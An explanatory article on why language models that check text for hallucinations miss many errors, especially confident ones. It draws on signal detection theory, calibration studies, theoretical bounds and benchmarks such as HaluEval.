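# Overconfidence in language models that check their own text for hallucinations

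## What it means for a model to check text for hallucinations

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The text is fluent and often right, but it sometimes contains false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. A common way to look for them is to ask a language model, either the one that wrote the text or another, whether the text contains anything false. A model used this way is called a detector, or a judge when it grades answers more generally.

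Detectors tend to judge text to be free of hallucinations, so they miss many errors. A missed error doesn't by itself show the cause. The detector may lack the knowledge to spot the error, accept nearly all text, judge its own writing more leniently, or be swayed by confident wording. A remedy for one of these causes may do nothing for the others, so it helps to define the terms first.

### What counts as a hallucination

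A hallucination is a statement in generated text that is false or that the given source does not support. A statement can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the source lists 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is a hallucination if the task was to report the year given in the source.

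A statement can also lack support without contradicting anything. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts two bad summaries of an article reporting that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. One contradicts the article by stating that the regulator rejected the vaccine. The other adds that China has started testing a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention.

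Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, would narrow the definition of hallucination to confident errors, because a flat "2001" gives readers no warning that it may be wrong, unlike "I'm not sure, but maybe 2001." Of the 91 papers they reviewed with "hallucination" in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The detection methods they re-tested flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors, so a test set full of hedged mistakes can make a method look better than it would on confident ones.

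### Asking a model to do the checking

Asking a model to check text for hallucinations is appealing mostly for practical reasons, because it takes only one question. Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* that some other detection methods read the model's internal states, which people who use a model only through a company's online interface cannot see. Other methods look facts up, which requires building a database and a search system for each use.

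The prompt was "Does the input contain misinformation? You must answer with yes or no", followed by ten worked examples and the sentence to check. One such sentence wrongly said that the Scottish musician Paul Mounsey was from Ireland, so the correct answer was "yes".

Checking is also cheap enough that a developer can afford to check every output. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol look for factual contradictions in 1,621 texts, which cost $3.33, or about a fifth of a cent per text. They also tried "decision models", which write no prose and return only a verdict from a fixed list, with a probability. Those did the same job for between 2 and 21 cents in total.

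### Whose text, and what the detector has at hand

In self-judgement, a model checks text that it wrote itself for hallucinations. Kadotani and colleagues expected this to be hard because the model checks a false sentence using the same probabilities that produced it. In their own test, however, they instructed the model to write the false sentences. The model was still the author, but writing a falsehood on request is not quite the same as making a mistake while answering.

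Text from a similar model is a separate case. The model that wrote it might come from the same company as the checker, or might only share much of its training material. Switching to another company's model gives less independence than one might hope. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across providers.

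Errors in text from an unrelated source, such as a person, need not fall where the detector's own knowledge is weak. If a detector misses more errors in its own text than in human text, it may be biased towards its own text, or its own errors may be the ones it is least able to notice.

The information a detector is given matters as much as who wrote the text. In reference-guided judging, the detector sees the correct answer or the source. For example, *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) gave its judges a trivia question, the accepted answers and a model's reply, and asked for a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". In reference-free judging, the detector has only the text and whatever facts it learned in training.

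Many real checks use outside evidence for some questions and not for others. Liu and colleagues supplied the source document when asking whether a text was faithful to it, but supplied no outside evidence when asking whether a text was factually true. Checking a single response for contradictions requires no outside evidence.

Knowing whether a model had a reference answer helps explain why it missed an error. Without one, the model may have missed the error because it lacked the relevant knowledge. That is a less likely explanation when the model is given the right answer, yet Thakur and colleagues found that their judge models still tended to mark answers "correct" when in doubt.

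### Three kinds of confidence

People call a model "confident" based on its internal probabilities, a confidence score it reports, or how its prose sounds, and these three signs often conflict.

**Internal probabilities.** At each step of writing, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, summarises them for a whole answer as the average log-probability per token:

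(1/L) × Σ log p(tᵢ | the tokens before tᵢ)

where L is the number of tokens in the answer. Another internal measure is P(True): show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and read off the probability that it gives to the word "true". These measures are not interchangeable with each other or with what a model reports. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the choice of measuring procedure can change which signal looks better, even for the same answers.

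A log-probability measures how expected the wording was, so a false statement can score highly. This danger is greatest when a model checks its own text, because a falsehood that training made likely when the model wrote it may well also be likely when the model checks it.

**Stated confidence** is the certainty a model reports in words or numbers when asked. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models to rate their answers from 0 to 10 and compared the ratings with the internal probabilities of those answers. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135, where 0 means no linear link and 1 a perfect one. They treat neither the ratings nor the probabilities as the truth about a model's uncertainty, since internal probabilities can also be badly wrong.

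A detector can also report how confident it is in its verdict. In tests by Liu and colleagues, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones. A system that sends only verdicts below 90% confidence for a second check would miss those errors.

Better calibration would help, but Cacioli explains why it isn't enough. In a well-calibrated model, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If 92.5% of the answers in a batch are right and a model reports 92.5% confidence in every one, its calibration is perfect, but the scores are useless for finding the wrong answers because they are all the same.

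A confident tone is wording that asserts a claim without hedges, whatever the model's actual certainty. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) had another model score the decisiveness of each step in a model's written reasoning from 0 to 1. One small DeepSeek model solved 63% of a set of competition mathematics problems with an average decisiveness of 0.83. On a much harder set of expert questions, its accuracy fell to 6%, but its decisiveness fell only to 0.68.

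Hedging phrases don't reliably indicate how confident a model is. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) finds that the same phrase goes with quite different internal confidence from one dataset to another. Any detector that reads a text also processes its tone, whether or not it has access to the writing model's probabilities, so it may mistake assertive wording for evidence.

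### Misses, false alarms and the threshold

Two rates describe a detector's performance. The detection rate, H, is the share of hallucinated texts that the detector flags. Some papers call H recall and others call it the true negative rate, depending on whether they treat hallucinated or correct texts as the "positive" case. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of correct texts that the detector flags.

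Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone. A detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026) stress in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* that a false alarm rate may fall because the model has become better at telling right from wrong, or only because it has become more reluctant to flag.

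Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for experiments on perception, separates the two. Imagine that every text gives the detector some amount of suspicion. Wrong texts arouse more of it on average, but the two groups overlap, and the detector flags whatever lies above a threshold. Discrimination is how well the detector separates true from false texts, wherever the threshold sits. Acceptance bias is its readiness to label texts correct, whatever its ability to tell them apart. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

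d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discrimination is measured by d' ("d-prime"), the distance between the detector's average suspicion for wrong texts and for right ones. At d' = 0 the detector flags both equally often. The criterion, c, locates the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. At c = 0 the detector leans neither way, and a positive c means that it leans towards letting texts through. The theory calls a positive c "conservative", which can be confusing because, as Mazaheri and Mazaheri note, a checker that is conservative about alleging errors is lenient towards the text.

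Suppose the detector checks 1,000 answers, of which 75 are wrong. It accepts 96% of the right answers and flags 25% of the wrong ones. These are round figures based on the rates *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports for model judges. The detector catches about 19 errors and misses about 56, and it also flags 37 of the 925 right answers. It is therefore correct on about 907 answers, or roughly 91%, which is lower than the 92.5% it would score by accepting every answer.

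With H = 0.25 and F = 0.04, d' is about 1.08, so the detector has some ability to tell right from wrong. But c is about 1.21, a strong lean towards acceptance that hides much of that ability. Keeping d' fixed and moving the threshold to the neutral point gives the middle row below.

| Detector | Errors caught (of 75) | Right answers flagged (of 925) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example, c = 1.21 | 19 | 37 | 91% |
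| Same d', neutral threshold, c = 0 | 53 | 273 | 70% |
| Calls everything correct | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |

The neutral detector catches almost three times as many errors but has by far the worst accuracy. Accuracy is a poor guide when errors are rare, because it treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. Acceptance bias also isn't always a defect. In the table, moving to the neutral threshold prevents about 34 misses but adds about 236 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is roughly seven times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true for a medical summary, but probably isn't for a list of film recommendations.

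Not all detectors lean towards acceptance, either. When Liu and colleagues had models compare texts with their sources, gpt-6-sol and a decision model, pplx, reached nearly the same balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on hallucinated texts and the accuracy on sound ones), about 83%. But pplx missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and raised false alarms on only 3.2% of the sound texts, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% and raised false alarms on 28.8%. Using the formulas, their d' values are similar, about 2.3 for pplx and 2.1 for gpt-6-sol. Their criteria have opposite signs, about +0.7 for pplx, which leans towards accepting texts, and −0.5 for gpt-6-sol, which leans towards flagging them.

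These quantities are approximations because the formulas assume that suspicion varies equally widely among right and wrong texts. Cacioli found unequal spreads in all 42 conditions of a test that used answer log-probabilities as the evidence. Many papers therefore report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which doesn't need this assumption. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong text gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, so pure guessing gives 0.5.

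The criterion depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports this effect in a related task, telling AI-written from human-written text. When the prompt gave the share of AI texts as 80% instead of 20%, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average, while d' changed by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons the criterion did not move, because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text regardless of the stated share.

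## Why confident errors escape a model's own check

A detector with a high threshold for flagging misses errors that it has the knowledge to spot. Changing the threshold does not help when a false belief caused the error, because a model checking its own answer has the same knowledge as when it wrote it, including that belief.

A model tends to write the answer to which it gives the highest probability, even if that probability is low. If it gives 30% to one birthday and less to every other date, it will tend to write that birthday, although the date is more likely wrong than right. When asked whether the date is correct, the model draws on the same knowledge, so it should answer "no". But if it had given a wrong date 90%, it should answer "yes" and miss the error. So a model that checks its own text flags only the errors it was unsure of.

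Suppose a model writes 300 answers, 100 of them wrong, and considers 40 of the wrong ones more than 50% likely to be correct. Even with perfect access to its own beliefs, the model would catch at most the other 60 errors. The table gives the remaining figures for this example.

| Model's belief in the answer | Answers | Right | Wrong | Verdict when it checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 60 | flags all |
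| 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | passes all |

This model is perfectly calibrated and flags exactly the answers it rates as more likely wrong than right, yet its detection rate is only 60%, with a false alarm rate of 20%. Flagging everything below 90% confidence would catch the other 40 errors, but it would also flag the 160 right answers with the same confidence. Poor discrimination therefore limits detection, and would do so even without acceptance bias. Overconfidence lowers the detection rate further by moving more errors into the lower row.

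### Can a check use more than the writing did?

Seeing a candidate answer can bring up facts that the question alone did not, so the argument is not quite right to assume that checking draws on nothing that writing didn't. For example, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 four times which US state produces the most peaches. Three answers correctly named California, and one named Georgia. The researchers then showed the model each answer separately and asked whether it was factual. The probability of "yes" was 0.98 or 0.99 for the California answers and 0.42 for Georgia.

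The check caught an error that was easy to catch. The model had written "Georgia" in only one of four tries, so its confidence was low, and from the argument we would already expect a check to catch low-confidence errors.

A model can also know a fact but answer wrongly under a particular prompt. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) reports many such cases. Mistral-7B correctly answered "Indian Ocean" when asked which ocean the Java Trench is part of, but answered "Pacific Ocean" when the prompt began with an instruction to be factual and precise. Llama-3.1-8B similarly changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Kim and colleagues call this type of error a semantic illusion, in which the model gets the original question wrong but gets at least one rewording right, although the rewording adds no information. They reserve "confabulation"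 for a wrong answer that the model gives, without expressing doubt, under every wording. Asking again in a fresh context can expose a semantic illusion but not a confabulation.

How much this exception matters depends on how common each type of error is. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues put each question to a model six times and counted the answer as known if all six replies were right. They then asked the known questions again with altered prompts, and the models got between 3.7% and 13.9% of them wrong. With the most natural prompts, Llama-3.1-8B got 5.2% of the 15,829 trivia questions it knew wrong, or about 825. It had failed all six tries on another 7,356. On a harder set of questions that people had typed into Google, it got about 745 known questions wrong and had failed all six tries on 14,739. Of the errors counted here, then, only about 10% on the trivia set and 5% on the harder set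 were on questions that the model demonstrably could answer, and on this evidence a fresh context corrects only a small minority of errors. The models are small and the questions short, and a larger model that knows more may make a larger share of its errors on questions it can answer.

Adding a correction to the models' internal activations fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on unknown ones. This gives some support to distinguishing the two kinds of error.

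A model can also bring more knowledge to the check by writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that in ten tries, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which first spells the word out letter by letter, reliably gets the correct answer, one.

The argument also assumes that the model has perfect access to its own beliefs, which is generous. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to tell which answer a 17-year-old had written and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For Claude Fable 5, the correlation between confidence and correctness was only 0.12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the much older GPT-4o, it was negative, so they tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. DeepSeek V4's ratings stayed close to their average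 of 88. This one task is unusual and perhaps nearly impossible, so it can't represent factual questions in general, but it does show that a current model's stated confidence can be almost useless for identifying its errors. Having written the answer may distort a model's stated confidence further, since *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models are more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own.

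### From bad judging to bad writing

Kalai and colleagues prove a link between judging text and writing it for base models, which have had pretraining (learning to imitate a large body of text) but no later training. They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. A judge must sort a test set into valid texts and errors. Half the set comes from the training data, which they assume is free of errors, and the other half is errors picked uniformly at random from E.

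The judge in the proof is the model's own writing probability. A text counts as valid if the model would write it with probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the judge's error rate on the "is it valid?" test. The last term, δ, compares the share of the model's output that lies above the cut with the share of the training text that does. It should be small after pretraining, because otherwise the model could fit the training text better just by scaling the probabilities above the cut up or down.

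The model writes each error that the judge wrongly accepts with probability above the threshold 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted can't exceed the total probability that the model writes one of them. If the judge rejects much of the valid training text, much of the model's own output must also fall below the threshold, to within δ. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, so the rest must be errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

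A question about a person's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong on 25% of its test, the model's error rate must be at least 50%, minus about half a percentage point and δ.

Kalai and colleagues also show where such errors come from. A model can learn facts that follow no pattern only if its training text includes them. The share of these facts that appear exactly once in that text estimates the share that never appear. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem lowers this bound by δ and by other corrections that total about two percentage points with 100 million training examples.

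The proof shows that a model that judges text badly will also make errors when it writes. It doesn't show that models can't spot their own hallucinations, because it doesn't establish the reverse, and because its judge faces random errors, while the errors a model actually writes are far from random.

If a model has no information about someone's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, each date gets 1/365. That is just below the judge's threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one. The model writes wrong dates nearly all the time, and the judge catches all of them. If the model instead gives a few dates 5% each, those dates are well above the threshold, and they are also the ones it will write most often. This particular judge misses confident errors by construction, because it accepts any error to which the model gives a high enough probability.

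### Why unsure errors get written at all

A model that assigns an answer only a 30% probability could reply "I don't know" instead, so Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable outside base models. They blame the way developers score models. Under the usual scheme, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is always the best policy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scheme, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), an overview of the field, adds that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards damages calibration.

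Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. With a confidence target of 90%, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing would raise the model's expected score only if it had more than a 90% chance of being right.

When a model checks its own text, the errors it can catch are its guesses. A model that already declines to answer when unsure makes fewer errors, but those that remain should be harder for it to find. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong.

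That is a large improvement, but gpt-5-thinking-mini was still wrong on 26 of every 48 questions it answered. If it mostly declined questions it was unsure about, those 26 errors had already passed something very like a self-check.

### What a detector can learn from correct examples

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat detection as a game. An adversary secretly picks one world from an infinite list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it. The adversary then shows the detector the chosen world's true statements one at a time, so that every one eventually appears. The detector can also query whether the language model would produce a given statement. After every step, the detector guesses whether the model hallucinates, meaning that the model can produce at least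 one statement outside the true set. The detector succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

One proof shows that a detector can succeed only if it could also identify the true world from the same examples. Learning theorists have known since 1980 that such identification is possible for very few collections of worlds.

Suppose a model produces every statement in an endless list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. A detector that has been shown the first 50 as examples of true statements can't tell whether the true ones end there. To be right when they do end, it must eventually settle on "hallucinates" if no new examples arrive. So even if every statement is true, an adversary can make the detector give the wrong verdict infinitely many times by repeating old examples for long enough after each new one.

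The problem goes away if the adversary must eventually show the false statements too, labelled as false. The detector can then guess "no hallucinations" until it sees a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce, and guess "hallucinates" from then on. This works for every countable collection of worlds.

The detector in the positive result can wait until someone labels one of the model's own errors, so the result doesn't help with a statement that nobody has labelled. OpenAI's companion piece gives a reason to doubt that labels generalise to arbitrary facts. A program trained on photos labelled with each pet's birthday can't work out the birthday of a new pet, even though training on labelled photos works for telling cats from dogs.

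The negative result also fits a base model judging from its pretraining alone much better than it fits the detectors people use. The theorem concerns a verdict on the whole model, with no prompts, unlimited computing and no deadline. A detector could fail at that task and still flag most false sentences. Current chat models are also trained on labelled errors, since later stages of training use human ratings of good and bad answers.

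### Wrong answers given with high certainty

Neither theorem gives the share of real errors that a model makes with high certainty. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, counted the high-certainty errors that a model makes on questions it can answer correctly.

The researchers tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, using both base versions and instruction-tuned ones, which are further trained to follow requests. They counted a question as known if the model answered it correctly in all six tries. They then asked the known questions in slightly different settings. In one, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students called Alice and Bob prepare for a test, and the prompt contains deliberate spelling mistakes. They classed wrong answers in these settings as hallucinations despite knowledge. Strict filters removed between 10% and 45% of the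 apparent hallucinations because they might be synonyms or variant wordings of the right answer.

Certainty had three measures:

- the probability of the answer's first token
- the gap between the two most probable first tokens
- semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary

For each measure of certainty, the researchers set the threshold that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still classified as certain.

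Instruction tuning increased confidence in hallucinations. About 20% of the base Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of 0.5 or more, while about 20% of the tuned version's had 0.9 or more. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one, or slightly more so. The high-certainty errors were also not random. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of these errors from the two settings overlapped by 27%, whereas random sets of the same size would overlap by under 4%.

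First-token probability alone would be weak evidence of a model's certainty. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), a model with half a billion parameters chose option D with almost no uncertainty in the token, yet five samples gave D, A, B, D and C. The samples were presumably drawn under looser settings, since a near-certain token would otherwise hardly vary. But Simhi and colleagues also found errors made with high certainty when they used semantic entropy, which is measured across samples.

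The 10% to 40% figure is a share of the hallucinations on known questions, which are a small part of all errors in these models. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded errors that come from a firmly held false belief, which are the errors the shared-knowledge argument is mainly about. Their measures also capture the model's certainty as it writes. Since the model gets the plain question right every time, a check that asks the question again might well expose the error, but a filter that passes every answer written with high certainty would let it through.

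Using a different model for the check might also help. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues compared pairs of models on questions both could answer, and the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%.

Common misconceptions come closer to firmly held false beliefs, because models repeat them with about as much certainty as they state facts. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong in the same way. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, but it distinguished the two barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.58.

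### Training a model to predict its own accuracy

A model may hold the information needed to spot its errors and lack only training in how to report it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this on ten small open-weight models in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*. They had the models estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic before answering them. Each topic was entirely in either the training set or the test set, so a model might train on surgery and be tested on ophthalmology.

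Accuracy on a question was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues compared it with consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are, wherever they fall:

consistency = 1 − H / log M

Consistency is 1 − H/log M, where H is the entropy of the model's answer probabilities, a measure of their spread, and M is the number of options. It is 0 when the probabilities are evenly spread and 1 when one option has all the probability. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong. Its accuracy, the probability it gives the correct option, is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

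Before training, the percentages that the models stated had almost no relation to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training it was 0.73. (Part of the gain may come from a change of method: the untrained models wrote a percentage, while for the trained ones the researchers read a score directly from the network's internal activations.)

Even after training improved it, the model's confidence followed the consistency of its answers more closely than their accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on unseen medical topics, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It was high on questions the model reliably got right, but also on many it reliably got wrong. Confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was well below that because it kept choosing the same wrong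 option.

In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). But the arithmetic test was very similar to the training material. The models had trained on easy additions and harder multiplications, and were tested on easy multiplications. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on medicine or academic subjects, their confidence again tracked consistency. Across all the test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more closely confidence tracked consistency.

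Yax and colleagues think training teaches a model how to read how concentrated its own beliefs are and, separately, which familiar topics it does well on. The first ability works for any question and appears early in training, while the second doesn't carry over to other topics. The model can't read whether a belief is true, because it can hold a false belief from its training text as firmly as a true one, and both can leave the same internal trace.

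This is the best direct evidence for the shared-knowledge argument, because the researchers trained the models on the right target and they were still confident in wrong beliefs. However, it doesn't test checking. The models rated themselves before answering and wrote out no reasoning, so they had no candidate answer to examine. They were also all much smaller than frontier models.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, found that some hallucinations produce internal states that largely overlap with those of factual output, so standard detection fails on them. Another class clusters apart and is easier to detect. On the popular misconceptions where semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58, *The Confidence Manifold* reports 0.77 to 0.92 for probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. So a model's internal states can carry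 some trace of an error that it asserts confidently. But a probe learns from answers labelled right or wrong, which a model checking its own text doesn't have. The results on medical questions also make it uncertain how well such a probe would work on unfamiliar topics.

### Evidence that self-checks work reasonably well

Kapikiran and colleagues are more optimistic. They tested five models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, 1,531 from MMLU (academic subjects) and 1,000 from MedMCQA (medical entrance exams), and measured confidence in nine ways. The simplest was P(True), the probability the model gives that a single answer is true. In others, the model chose among four of its own answers, sometimes with "none of the above" added. Two involved no check and used only the probability the model had assigned to the answer when writing it.

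The table gives, for each model and test, the highest accuracy and the highest AUROC that any of the nine methods reached.

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74%, 0.71 | 64%, 0.62 | 45%, 0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64%, 0.69 | 65%, 0.65 | 44%, 0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62%, 0.73 | 52%, 0.69 | 32%, 0.69 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 51%, 0.73 | 42%, 0.70 | 21%, 0.70 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 40%, 0.62 | 36%, 0.72 | 22%, 0.74 |

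Accuracy falls steeply as models get smaller, but AUROC doesn't. On the medical questions, Ministral-3-3B was right less than half as often as GPT-4.1, yet its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that a model needn't be very capable to judge its own reliability.

The word "reasonably" in the paper's title is generous. The paper calls AUROC "calibration", but it measures discrimination, and an AUROC of 0.70 is modest. With a neutral threshold and the usual bell-curve assumptions, such a detector catches about 64% of errors and flags 36% of right answers. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the results also inflates the scores, since nobody would know in advance which method to use. For GPT-OSS-120B, P(True) was at chance on all three tests. In six of the fifteen cells, the plain writing probability gave the best AUROC, so asking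 the model to check its answer added nothing there.

The finding doesn't conflict with the shared-knowledge argument either. The invented model at the start of this section, with its two levels of belief, has an AUROC of exactly 0.70, yet it misses 40% of its errors. A small model makes many low-confidence errors, and these keep its AUROC fairly high even when it also makes many confident ones.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) report a result that is harder to reconcile with the argument. They asked two models 100 trivia questions and had them give a confidence figure with each answer. The AUROCs for these confidence figures were 0.956 and 0.937. When they drew three more answers to each question, one model repeated four of its nine errors every time, and the other repeated two of its eight.

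If stated confidence tracked only consistency, those repeated errors would look just like right answers, and the AUROCs could not exceed about 0.78 and 0.88. The actual figures are higher, so the models must have reported some doubt even about errors they made consistently.

Seventeen errors are very little evidence for that, and the trivia questions were easy for both models. The confidence scores also changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average when Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again with equivalent prompts. With a cut-off of 0.8, those changes reversed between 4% and 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

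## Tests in which the right label is known

To measure a detection rate, researchers need texts they already know to be right or wrong. They can plant errors in correct texts, or collect what models write and have people label it. Planting is popular because natural hallucinations are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains when introducing a new benchmark. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted. *Mycelium* (2026), a comparison of hallucination benchmarks, warns that results on planted errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones.

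### Errors written to order

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write false versions of 30,000 correct texts: 10,000 each of answers to questions, lines of dialogue and news summaries. The models they tested are long out of date, but researchers still build tests in much the same way. For each question, they gave ChatGPT the right answer and some relevant facts, and told it to write a plausible but wrong answer. One example in the instructions replaced "U.S. Highway 60" with "U.S. Highway 70". The instructions listed four ways to go wrong: contradict the facts, misread the question, answer too generally or too specifically, or draw a conclusion that the facts don't support.

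ChatGPT wrote two false versions of each text, one with the instructions given all at once and one with them given piece by piece. The test used the version that ChatGPT judged more plausible, so by design it favours errors that look right to ChatGPT.

The researchers then showed each model either the correct or the false version, picked at random, and asked whether it contained a hallucination. ChatGPT correctly judged 62.59% of the answers, 72.40% of the dialogue lines and 58.53% of the summaries, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

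Li and colleagues also counted the false texts that ChatGPT failed to flag: 3,109 answers, 891 lines of dialogue and 3,868 summaries. The paper doesn't give detection or false alarm rates. The rough estimates below assume that about half of each 10,000 texts were false, as random picking implies.

| Task | Detection rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 38% | 13% | 0.8 | +0.7 |
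| Dialogue | 82% | 37% | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Summaries | 23% | 6% | 0.8 | +1.2 |

ChatGPT leaned strongly towards accepting summaries, less strongly towards accepting answers, and slightly towards flagging dialogue. The result for summaries is the most surprising, because ChatGPT had the article to compare them with and still missed about 77% of the false ones. Missing knowledge is unlikely to explain this, although one wrong detail can be hard to find when the article is long.

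Adding relevant facts from Wikipedia to the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on answers to questions from 62.59% to 76.83%, but raised its accuracy on dialogue by only 1.4 points. Asking for reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy slightly on summaries, to 61.21%, but lowered it on questions, to 59.58%. In a third trial, the researchers supplied the correct text for contrast, and accuracy on questions fell to 49.19%, no better than guessing. They suspect that the true and false versions were so similar that seeing both confused the model.

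*HaluEval* also contains 5,000 ChatGPT responses to general requests. The errors in them are natural, but the sample isn't typical because the researchers kept the requests on which ChatGPT's answers varied most from one try to the next. Three people checked each response for hallucinations and found them in 977, or 19.5%. A detector that always answered "no hallucination" would therefore score 80.5%, slightly more than the 79.44% ChatGPT scored as a detector.

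Two older OpenAI models scored 80.42% and 80.40%, almost exactly what a detector would score by accepting every response. The small open models Vicuna and Llama 2 scored 19.48% and 20.46%, close to what a detector would score by flagging every response. Accuracy alone can't confirm that these models gave the same verdict nearly every time, but it is no evidence that they did better than that. ChatGPT's own result is less certain, since another table in the paper gives its accuracy on the general responses as 86.22%, which would be better than accepting every response.

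Friel and Sanyal (2023), in *ChainPoll*, raise a different objection. They worked for Galileo, a company with its own hallucination detector, and rejected *HaluEval* as test data for it because the false answers to questions were much longer than the true ones, averaging 66 characters against 14. About 90% of the true answers had fewer than 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. On an even mix of true and false answers, a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would therefore have an accuracy of about 92.5%, some 30 points above ChatGPT's, without using any knowledge of the facts.

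The length gap arose because the true answers came from an existing set of questions with very short answers, such as "Conservative", while ChatGPT wrote the false ones and was allowed about five extra words. The objection is serious for any detector trained on *HaluEval*, because the detector could learn to judge answers by their length. It does less to explain ChatGPT's poor score, because ChatGPT was not trained on the labels and evidently didn't use length as a clue. The gap may even have lowered ChatGPT's score, if a fuller answer looks more convincing than a single word.

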